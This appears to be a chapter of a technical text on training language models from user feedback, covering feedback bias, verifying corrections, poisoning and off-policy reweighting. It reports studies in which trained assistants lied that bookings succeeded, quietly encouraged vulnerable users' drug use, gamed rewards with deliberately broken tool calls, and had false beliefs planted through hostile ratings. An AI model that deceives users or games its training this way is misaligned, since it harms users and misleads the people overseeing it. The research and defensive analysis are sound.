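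### Learning to win approval

In Kongsilp's runs, the model made mistakes and the judge accepted them. Training can also push a model towards outputs that win approval they don't deserve. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users several months before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

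The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeated training made approved replies more likely. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

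In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use, and a small minority approved when the assistant encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users reacted this way, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversations and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

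The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real ones. Later research on real users supports parts of their argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, by their risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This suggests that training on thumbs-up could reinforce the behaviour, though it doesn't show that such training caused it.

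*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a similar gap between immediate reactions and later results in AI companionship. A relationship-seeking model lifted people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and people's psychological and social health didn't improve. A company that trained on mood right after each conversation would still favour the relationship-seeking model.

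### Checking the result or simulating it

For the flight, the company did not need to rely on thanks. A program could have compared the date on the ticket with the date in the request as soon as the booking went through, and found the mistake at 10:02. Kongsilp recommends using verified outcomes where they exist and trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result.

Many results cannot be checked this simply. A hotel may match every stated requirement and still be a poor choice. Liang and colleagues propose simulating what happens after the user follows the advice and only then asking for a rating, a method they call hindsight simulation.

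Their shopping task shows why the timing of feedback matters. A chatbot knows the features and prices of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scores 0.8.

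Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three available has it. The chatbot falsely claims that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. If the customer values a suitable television at 0.8 and an unsuitable one at −1, the expected value of buying it is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so a customer who rates the answers by expected value will rate the false one higher. Once the customer learns that the television isn't 8K, the purchase is worth −1 and the honest answer gets the higher rating.

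During training, a 70-billion-parameter language model played the customer. It chose whether to buy, received the simulated outcome and then judged which of two conversations had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Training on immediate ratings reduced real value in all three tasks, while training on hindsight ratings increased it.

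They also tested two of the trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Each participant used one, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, rated the service again and could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
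| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two assistants about equally, so a company using only those ratings would have had no reason to reject the worse one. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the real value of their decisions.

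The study gives good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn the facts, but less evidence about whether a company can simulate those facts. The participants weren't spending their own money on products they needed, and the researchers already knew every product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user. A company could easily break that condition. Its simulation of the trip has to start from the ticket, because one that starts from the confirmation message will have the traveller arrive at the airport on the right day even if the ticket is for another date.

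### Waiting for real consequences

The remaining option is to wait until users have experienced the result. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight people who used chatbots in their everyday lives for two weeks. A browser extension asked them to rate a conversation soon after it ended. If they later opened an email, such as a booking confirmation, on the same topic and with similar wording, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate it again. On average, the second rating came 44 hours after the first.

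Participants lowered their trust in the answer 32 times and raised it 8 times, a statistically significant difference. They lowered their accuracy ratings 20 times and raised them 3 times, but that change wasn't significant. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. The size of the shift may not hold elsewhere, because the study had so few participants and 69% of the conversations were about homework.

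The method was expensive for what it collected. Participants earned between $40 and $100, and only 71 of 182 conversations received both ratings. The extension also had to read participants' email to time its questions. A company would need permission for that, and the users who agreed might differ from those who refused. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. *Position* (2026) notes that immediate ratings are commercially attractive because they are cheap to collect and easy to train on. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measures of users' long-term welfare into training feedback, which would require still longer observation.

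Companies can observe returns and cancellations without asking users anything extra. Kongsilp suggests learning from these actions because politeness doesn't distort them, although they arrive only after a delay. Users also return or cancel things for reasons unrelated to the assistant's output. Suppose users thank an assistant for 1,000 flight bookings, 100 of which have the wrong date. If the company accepts every booking that the user hasn't cancelled, it will accept any of those 100 that users haven't cancelled yet.

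| Days waited | Wrong bookings cancelled | Correct bookings cancelled | Bookings accepted | Wrong lessons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 920 | 4.3% |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 865 | 1.2% |

When the company waits longer, a smaller share of the accepted bookings are wrong. But cancellations become a less reliable reason to penalise the assistant, because more users change their plans as time passes. After 3 days, 25% of the cancelled bookings were correct, and after 30 days 33% were. The company can safely leave a cancelled booking out of the training data, but it should look for the reason for the cancellation before it penalises the assistant.

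Some failures never have consequences that the company can see. *Who's in Charge?* found users who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, but notes that others may never return to say so. Most users who acted on false beliefs that the assistant had supported still held those beliefs in the conversations studied, so waiting longer wouldn't have turned their approval into a complaint.

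Meanwhile, the assistant keeps making the mistake. If it makes 1,000 of these bookings a day and retraining would halve the errors, each day of delay gives 50 more travellers a wrong ticket. Waiting 30 days instead of 3 would reduce the wrong lessons from 4.3% to 1.2%, but would lead to 1,350 more wrong bookings. The delay model from advertising can estimate how many cancellations are still to come, but not which bookings they will affect. Comparing tickets with requests would catch the wrong dates on the first day, so the company could limit the long wait to problems that only the traveller can discover, such as a connection too short to make.

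## Filtering and checking corrections before training

A user who has opened the ticket can still be wrong about it. If the user in the flight example had misremembered the original request and written "I said the 16th", a company that trained on the message would teach the assistant to replace one wrong date with another. The company therefore has to check corrections before it trains on them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that fewer cases need the more demanding ones.

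### Duplicates and private data

One complaint can enter the log several times. A user might press thumbs-down twice, write "wrong date" and then call support. Once the company has matched these reports to booking-1, it can merge them into one correction. It shouldn't merge reports from different users, because the number of people who report the same problem is itself evidence.

A correction about a booking may contain a name, ticket number or passport number, and a model trained on it might repeat these details to someone else. Liu and colleagues list privacy leakage among the risks of training on conversations. The company can replace the details with placeholders in the training copy. But the checking program needs the real ticket number to look up the booking, so the company should keep the original in a restricted store that only this program can read.

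### Testing whether the correction is true

How the company should check a correction depends on what the user claims. If a user says that some code is broken, the company can run it. If a user disputes a fact, the company can consult a source that neither the user nor the model wrote. In the flight example, the company can settle the question by comparing the ticket with the original request.

Some complaints can be checked using only the conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence and objects, "I said YES or NO only." A program can confirm that by counting words. Other complaints depend on the company's rules. *WildReward* notes that some users object when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, so the company has to check the refusal against its policy. Complaints about refusals are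 probably a small part of the log, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses they sampled, whether or not users had complained.

Any test will make some mistakes. For example, if 70% of 1,000 corrections are right, a verifier might pass 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 700 | 300 | 70% |
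| Passed | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| Rejected | 70 | 270 | 21% |

As with Kongsilp's reaction reader, the share of passed corrections that are right depends on the share that were right before filtering. If only 30% of the incoming corrections were right, 79% of those passed would be. A second verifier with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the 630 right and 30 wrong corrections passed in the table to 567 and 3. But if both verifiers are language models that learned the same outdated fact, the second may also pass all 30 wrong corrections.

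Checking a correction also takes effort, and *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when it is worthwhile. If π is the probability that the correction is right, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − π) times the harm of a wrong acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected loss of π times the harm of a wrong rejection. A check that always settles the question is worthwhile if its effort, measured on the same scale, is less than either expected loss and less than the effort of asking the user. For example, if π is 0.7, the harm of learning something false is 20 and the harm of losing a true correction is 5, then accepting has an expected loss of 6 and rejecting has one of 3.5, both far greater than the effort of looking up a ticket.

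Cheng and colleagues tested the rule in a text simulation of household tasks, where a simulated person told the program that an object was in a certain place. Inspecting the place always gave the right answer, because the simulation listed everything there. When the program also used counts of where objects usually are, it could skip some inspections and its total cost fell, with four errors in each of two sets of more than 300 claims. The experiment didn't clearly show that inspecting was better than asking the person, and it involved no real users.

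### Comparing reports from different users

When the company can't check a claim directly, it can see whether other users report the same thing. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each user who corrects it is right 70% of the time. If three users independently give the same correction, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three copied the correction from the same web page, their reports count as one, and the probability stays at 70%.

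Two conflicting reports may both be right. For example, two travellers may have different baggage limits, 23 kg and 30 kg, because they bought different fares. The company should therefore compare only reports made under the same conditions.

### Mistaken and hostile users

Some users give false feedback on purpose. Before ChatGPT's release, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a small classifier trained on users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the users were hostile and gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

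To find suspicious labels, the researchers repeatedly trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, remove every label from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test data. The last column covers users who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe.

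| Filter | All users honest | Half give mostly wrong labels | Half label subtle unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Using both filters worked best against ordinary hostile users, although only 54% of the labels it removed were wrong. All three filters did slight damage when every user was honest, and they worsened results in the last column. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had nothing to judge them by.

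The problem also occurs outside simulations. Paid reviewers rated a sample of messages that people sent to Meta's public BlenderBot 3 chatbot. They rated 31% as poor, and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate. Scoring each message together with the sender's other messages identified poor ones better than scoring each message alone.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user who can only write requests and rate the answers could plant a false belief in a model. They used simulated feedback to train models with about 7 billion weights. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were hostile, the model chose false statements about invented creatures on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% with no hostile ratings to 73% with 100 hostile ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Scores on a general-knowledge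 test barely changed, so that test would not have exposed the problem.

The effect was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. At the lower volumes, they went back to their original answers about the creatures and the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception, and it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial companies use, so their results show a weakness in the training method rather than in any particular product.

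The success of the false-news attack depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share of the data, so a fixed limit on each user's contributions is safer than a percentage limit. A rule that no user may supply more than 0.1% of the lessons would allow one user 1,000 ratings in a set of a million, ten times the number that worked in the experiment. If each user can contribute only three lessons per update, someone who wants to place 100 ratings needs 34 accounts. A company can also set a limit for each claim, so that a sudden run of ratings in favour of one unusual statement goes to a reviewer, whichever accounts it comes from.

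A limit on lessons per user may improve the training data even without an attack. Jin and colleagues compared two training sets of similar size and found that conversations from 1,268 users produced a better model than conversations from 10 users. The limit applies only to lessons, so a user who finds 50 genuine faults can still report all of them to the developers.

### Human review and the final decision

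Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the company should send them the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The rule from Cheng and colleagues applies here too. A correction that passes the verifier has about a 95% probability of being right. With the earlier losses of 20 for accepting a wrong correction and 5 for rejecting a right one, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.9, so a review that costs 2 isn't worthwhile. If the correction concerns a medicine dose and a wrong lesson would do 200 units of harm, the expected loss is 9.1 for accepting and 4.8 for rejecting. Both exceed the cost of a review, so the company should pay for one. The company should also send reviewers the cases where sources or users disagree.

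A true correction may still not belong in the training data, because it may apply only to the person who made it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model decide which complaints from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

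Facts that change are better kept outside the model. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes a system that turns a relevant comment into a short factual statement for a knowledge base. In one example, a comment corrects an outdated answer about who is president of the United States. After the next election, the company can replace the resulting statement without retraining the model.

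| Reaction | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "I said YES or NO only" | The answer was a full sentence | Lesson |
| "Wrong date" | The ticket says 14 June and the request 15 June, but a misfiled note caused the error | Bug report about the memory |
| "The limit is 30 kg" | The airline's record for this fare says 23 kg | Nothing |
| "Make it vegan" | True only for this user | No general lesson; perhaps a note in the user's own memory |
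| Thanks for a booking | The user had not yet seen the ticket | Nothing until the company has checked the ticket |

### Whether extracted corrections improve a model

Even after these steps, training on users' corrections may not help. Liu and colleagues tested it with conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which users mostly tried out and compared models. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per run. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 of the longer and more complex questions in WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat.

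| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state precisely what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows such instructions less closely. In the pasta example, training on a plain request for pasta paired with a vegan recipe could teach the model to add a condition that the request didn't contain.

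Many of the messages identified as complaints may not have been complaints. When Liu and colleagues checked their automatic detector on fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

Jin and colleagues filtered their data much more strictly. They discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, then applied a second filter for overall quality. They report that using these filters increased the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on a test based on real users' conversations, and from 3.3 to 17.7 on standard tests. They also trained on preference pairs and gave the model a summary of each user's preferences. They judged the results partly by how well they suited that user, whereas Liu and colleagues used general test questions with no particular user in mind.

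The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. On two standard tests, Jin and colleagues' model scored 35.2 and 51.2, while a model trained on rewrites that ignored the feedback scored 34.7 and 50.0. The users' comments therefore added about one point at most, and the benefit was larger when the judge considered what a particular user wanted. Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users who pointed to mistakes that human annotators had already confirmed.

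Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the usual way of comparing answers hides the value of feedback. They made 500 good answers wrong in four ways, then asked a large and a small model to improve them with and without a comment on the error. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that seemed to apply to everyone.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
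|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Another language model then compared the two improved answers without seeing the feedback. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed a planted error, the judge chose that answer 81% of the time for the small model but 55% for the large one. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge did worst on problems the large model couldn't fix without help, which suggests that models miss the same errors when judging as when writing.

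The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real complaints its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An answer can do what a user asked and still be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved individual answers but did not train a model on them.

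Their argument explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. On LMSYS, answers written with the complaint beat answers written from scratch in only 19% of comparisons when the scoring model wasn't shown the complaint, and in 48% when it was. The argument doesn't explain the lower scores on WildBench as easily, because those questions have no earlier complaint for a judge to miss. A company can still apply the argument by checking whether a rewrite fixes the problem the user reported, as well as whether it looks better overall.

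Companies are also selective about which reactions they use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat system whose developers trained models to predict many kinds of user reaction. To choose training examples, they used only the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, because these gave the most reliable results.

### Filters that teach the wrong behaviour

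Discarding bad data can change what a model learns. Cursor's coding model uses tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues report that the company at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. If the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call is left out of training and so counts as 0. Training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and, since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls more likely. At a 90% success rate, an honest attempt averages +0.8, so training doesn't discourage it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

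The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right choice, so the company couldn't simply penalise questions. The company saw in its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

The same thing could happen with corrections. If a company discards every booking complaint that it can't match to a ticket, an assistant that leaves ticket numbers out of its records won't be penalized for wrong dates. To catch this, the company can record why it discards each example and check whether any reason becomes more common from one version to the next, especially on difficult tasks.

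### Checking skills before the assistant stores them

An assistant that writes its own skills needs these checks even sooner, because it may use a faulty skill in the next task. It may also consult that skill when writing new ones and repeat the fault in them. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Tencent with an assistant that worked on 50 command-line tasks in five rounds and wrote new skills after each round.

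| Round | Success without checks | Skills in use | Success with checks | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

A program first checked that each skill had the required format. The assistant then tried 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and a language model looked for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Because two harmless skills can give conflicting instructions, a final step added skills to the working set one at a time and kept each only if it improved the results of the whole set. Leaving out the trial on separate tasks lowered the final success rate from 72% to 62%, and leaving out the final step lowered it to 64%. Leaving out the format check had the smallest effect, a drop of 2 points.

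Deleting faulty skills afterwards helped much less. Without checks, the success rate had fallen by 12.3 points between the third and fifth rounds. Removing the eight skills the researchers identified as harmful recovered 1.7 of those points, and also removing every skill derived from them recovered 6.7 in total. One faulty skill, for resolving conflicts between versions of a file, had led to two more. After the researchers deleted the original, the assistant still failed four of seven related tasks.

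Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but a company that had saved the whole library after the third round could have restored it and lost only the later skills. The experiment was also small. The assistant was scored on the same 50 tasks it learned its skills from, and the margins of error in individual rounds overlap. On 25 tasks it had not learned from, the checked skills raised its success rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. On a separate set of 200 simpler commands, it scored 69.0% with the checked library and 65.5% with the unchecked one.

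The way faults spread is therefore a stronger reason to check corrections first than these particular scores. A skill based on a user's mistaken correction about baggage limits could shape later skills for changing flights and claiming refunds, and those skills might not mention the original. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries don't record which skills the assistant had in its context when it wrote a new one. A company that keeps this record can at least find the later skills and recheck them.

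## Training on feedback about an earlier version

A correction can pass every check and still be about a version that users no longer have. In the flight example, the booking and the complaint both happened under version A, but any training after 15:00 will change version B.

Training version B on feedback about version A's output can be useless or harmful. If B already reads dates correctly, another penalty for "14 June" may teach it to avoid that date even when a user asks for it. If B now gets the day right and the month wrong, a penalty on A's words won't correct the new error. B may also run with different instructions or skills, so the company has to choose which set to put before A's output in the training example. Using A's set trains B for a situation that no longer occurs, while using B's set trains it on a combination that never occurred.

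### Reweighting old outputs

On-policy training uses outputs from the version the company is currently training. Off-policy training uses outputs from an earlier one. The standard form of reinforcement learning needs the first kind, for a reason that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab is Cursor's model for suggesting code as a developer types. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Training then relies on this fact:

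gradient of the average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the output's log-probability)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights. The average on the right runs over outputs drawn from the model itself, so each kind of output counts as often as the model produces it. After one update, the proportions of the old outputs no longer match how often the model produces each kind.

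Importance weights correct the proportions. Let P_A(y) and P_B(y) be the probabilities that the two versions give output y for a request, and r(y) its reward. B's average reward is:

Σ P_B(y)·r(y) = Σ P_A(y)·[P_B(y)/P_A(y)]·r(y)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from A, so a company can estimate it from n outputs in A's log:

estimate = (1/n)·Σ rᵢ·P_B(yᵢ)/P_A(yᵢ)

Suppose A books the wrong day with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.05. A's log of 1,000 such bookings contains 300 wrong ones, each with a reward of −1, and 700 right ones, each with a reward of +1, so A's average reward is +0.4. To estimate B's average from the same log, each wrong booking gets a weight of 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, and each right one a weight of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. The weighted rewards add up to −50 + 950 = 900, and dividing by the 1,000 bookings gives +0.90. This matches B's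 true average, 0.95 − 0.05, and no user had to interact with B. In training, the same weights multiply each output's contribution to the update.

The estimate is valid only if A could have produced every output that B might produce. If B repeats the date to the customer before paying and A never did, the log contains no data on how users respond to that. A simple check is to average the weights, which should come to about 1. An average of 0.4 means that the log covers only about 40% of what B does.

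The recorded propensities must also match A's actual output probabilities, and an output must receive the same reward under either version. A new booking tool can break the second condition because the same steps may now have a different result, but new instructions alone don't, since they only change the probability that B gives each output. Reweighting also can't correct a wrong label, so the +1 for "Perfect, thanks." remains just as misleading.

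Propensity correction cannot be used with some logs. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) worked with a system that turns questions such as "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance" into map-database queries. The system always gave its most probable query, so every propensity was 1 and the log contained no alternatives. Lawrence and Riezler instead multiplied each logged query's reward by the new model's probability for that query, summed the results, and divided by the new model's total probability for all the logged queries. They trained the new model to maximize this score. Because of the division, the score also rises when a wrong query becomes less likely. The division also introduces a bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

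Nine people judged the parts of about 1,000 logged queries. Training on their judgements raised the F1 score from 57.45 to 58.44. Imitating only the queries they had marked fully correct raised it to 57.79, a gain that could be due to chance. With simulated feedback on 22,765 queries, the two methods scored 64.41 and 63.22, respectively. Feedback on an earlier version can therefore help, although most of the gain here came from having more feedback.

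### Why the weights fail on long answers

An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and an answer may have hundreds of tokens, while a booking date has only a few. If B gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 1.02 times A's, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. At 0.98 times, it is about 0.018. Differences of 2% per token can therefore make one answer count thousands of times as much as another.

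Suppose ten answers enter an update, one with a weight of 52 and nine with a weight of 1. The usual measure of how much information they carry is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 61² / (52² + 9) ≈ 1.4

When one of ten answers gets most of the weight, the company learns about as much as it would from one or two answers. If that heavily weighted answer has the wrong label, the whole update goes in the wrong direction.

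Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, studied asynchronous training, where some machines generate answers while others update the model. This saves time, but the answers come from a version of the model that is several updates old. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers up to 10 updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the model moved sharply away from the version that had produced the data, and its accuracy collapsed, even though they had capped every importance weight at 8.

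Their remedy scales each update by the square root of the batch's effective share, so less informative data produce smaller updates. The ten answers above, with an effective share of 14%, would get an update 37% of the normal size. They also changed the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward, to reduce the influence of heavily weighted answers. With both changes, training took 31% less computing time than training on fresh data, and the model scored 71.6% on the mathematics test, compared with 72.0%. Training stayed stable even with answers 128 updates old.

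### Caps, clipping and the bias they bring

Capping the weights limits how much one heavily weighted answer can distort the estimate. With a cap of 8, the ten answers carry as much information as about four, instead of 1.4. But the cap also biases the estimate for the outputs that the new version favours most.

Suppose the old version, A, repeats the date before paying in 1% of bookings, and the new version, B, does so in 60%. These bookings always score +1, and all others average +0.4 under either version, so the true averages are 0.41 for A and 0.76 for B. When the company estimates B's average from feedback on A, the correct weight for a booking with a repeated date is 60, the ratio of 60% to 1%. If the company caps the weight at 8, B's estimated average drops to 0.24, and B looks worse than A.

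Many training methods clip the ratio for each token instead, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once training has made a praised token 20% more likely than it was under the old version, or a penalised token 20% less likely, that token stops contributing. This prevents large changes to the model, but as the data age, more tokens fall outside the range, so the model learns less. *BAPO* (2025) also found that a model's outputs lost variety faster when it was trained on older data.

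Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested the extreme case of using one batch of answers for 1,024 updates. With the usual range, the model stopped improving early. With a range of 0 to 5, it learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that the current model had almost stopped producing, and specifically to the text after that token.

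In the flight booking example, B would hardly ever write "14 June" in response to this request. But once those words are in the text, the rest of the confirmation, such as "Your flight is booked", is about as likely under B as it was under A. The ratios for the rest of the confirmation are therefore near 1, so clipping doesn't affect it, and B still learns to avoid an ordinary confirmation because of a mistake it now rarely makes.

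Tian and colleagues solved this by dropping a low-scoring answer once any token in it had become far less likely, for example 10,000 times less likely. This let them keep the wider range. Over 4,096 updates they generated new answers only four times, compared with 1,024 times in the standard method. Accuracy matched or beat the standard method on four of five models, and training took about two thirds as long. Dropping these answers introduces its own bias, because the model no longer learns from mistakes it has almost stopped making, but those mistakes least need correcting.

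### What old data cost in recent experiments

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, directly measured the effect of the answers' age. They trained four models on mathematics problems, using either fresh answers or answers 16 updates old, and averaged their accuracy over seven tests.

| Model | Fresh answers | 16 updates old | 16 updates old, with their correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
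| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Successive updates point in almost unrelated directions when the data is fresh, but in similar directions when the data is old, so the model keeps moving the same way until it overshoots. The correction shrinks the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if it is too similar to the previous one. Without the correction, the smallest Qwen model collapsed after about 220 updates when the answers were 8 updates old, after 150 when they were 16 updates old, and after 130 when they were 32 updates old.

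The damage can also increase sharply as the delay grows. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 100 updates and varied how often the model generating the answers received the new weights. Uncorrected training ended at 74% to 78% accuracy with a refresh every 64 updates, but at 10% to 28% with a refresh after 96. Capped importance weights kept accuracy at 76% to 79% with the 96-update interval.

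Pan's comparison was wrong at first because the software had used the model in training to recompute the old version's probabilities. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, and the clipping never took effect, although the two versions had drifted far apart. A company that reuses old logs would make the same mistake if it failed to store A's propensities and used B's instead, and the data would look fresh in its logs.

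Pan's model tolerated 64 updates between refreshes, while Xu and colleagues' model broke down with answers only 8 updates old. These ages aren't directly comparable, because an update can move the model further in one experiment than in another. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the largest safe learning rate, which sets the size of an update, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. If a company doubles the interval, it should halve the rate. However, a lower rate can also just delay collapse. Among their runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the time before collapse, so a short trial may end before the collapse happens.

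The simplest protection is an age limit, which discards data older than a set number of model updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes between data aging while the model writes an answer and data aging while waiting to be used in training. It also notes that a tight limit keeps data fresh but can leave machines idle. When training uses user feedback, answers also age while the company waits for users to react, and faster machines don't shorten that wait.

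Age limits can also remove mainly hard problems, because harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. In *DORA* (2026), answers one version old were 47% longer than fresh answers and were right less often (55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9%). The accuracy gap disappeared when the comparison used problems of equal difficulty, which suggests that it came from the harder problems rather than from the age of the answers.

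A time limit on user feedback would mainly remove complaints that arrive late. In the earlier case of 1,000 answers, a one-day limit would exclude 37 of the 100 complaints.

All these experiments used problems with answers that a program can check, and only the weights changed between versions. They show how much the age of feedback alone can worsen training results, but a deployed assistant may get new tools, instructions and users along with new weights.

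### Shortening the cycle

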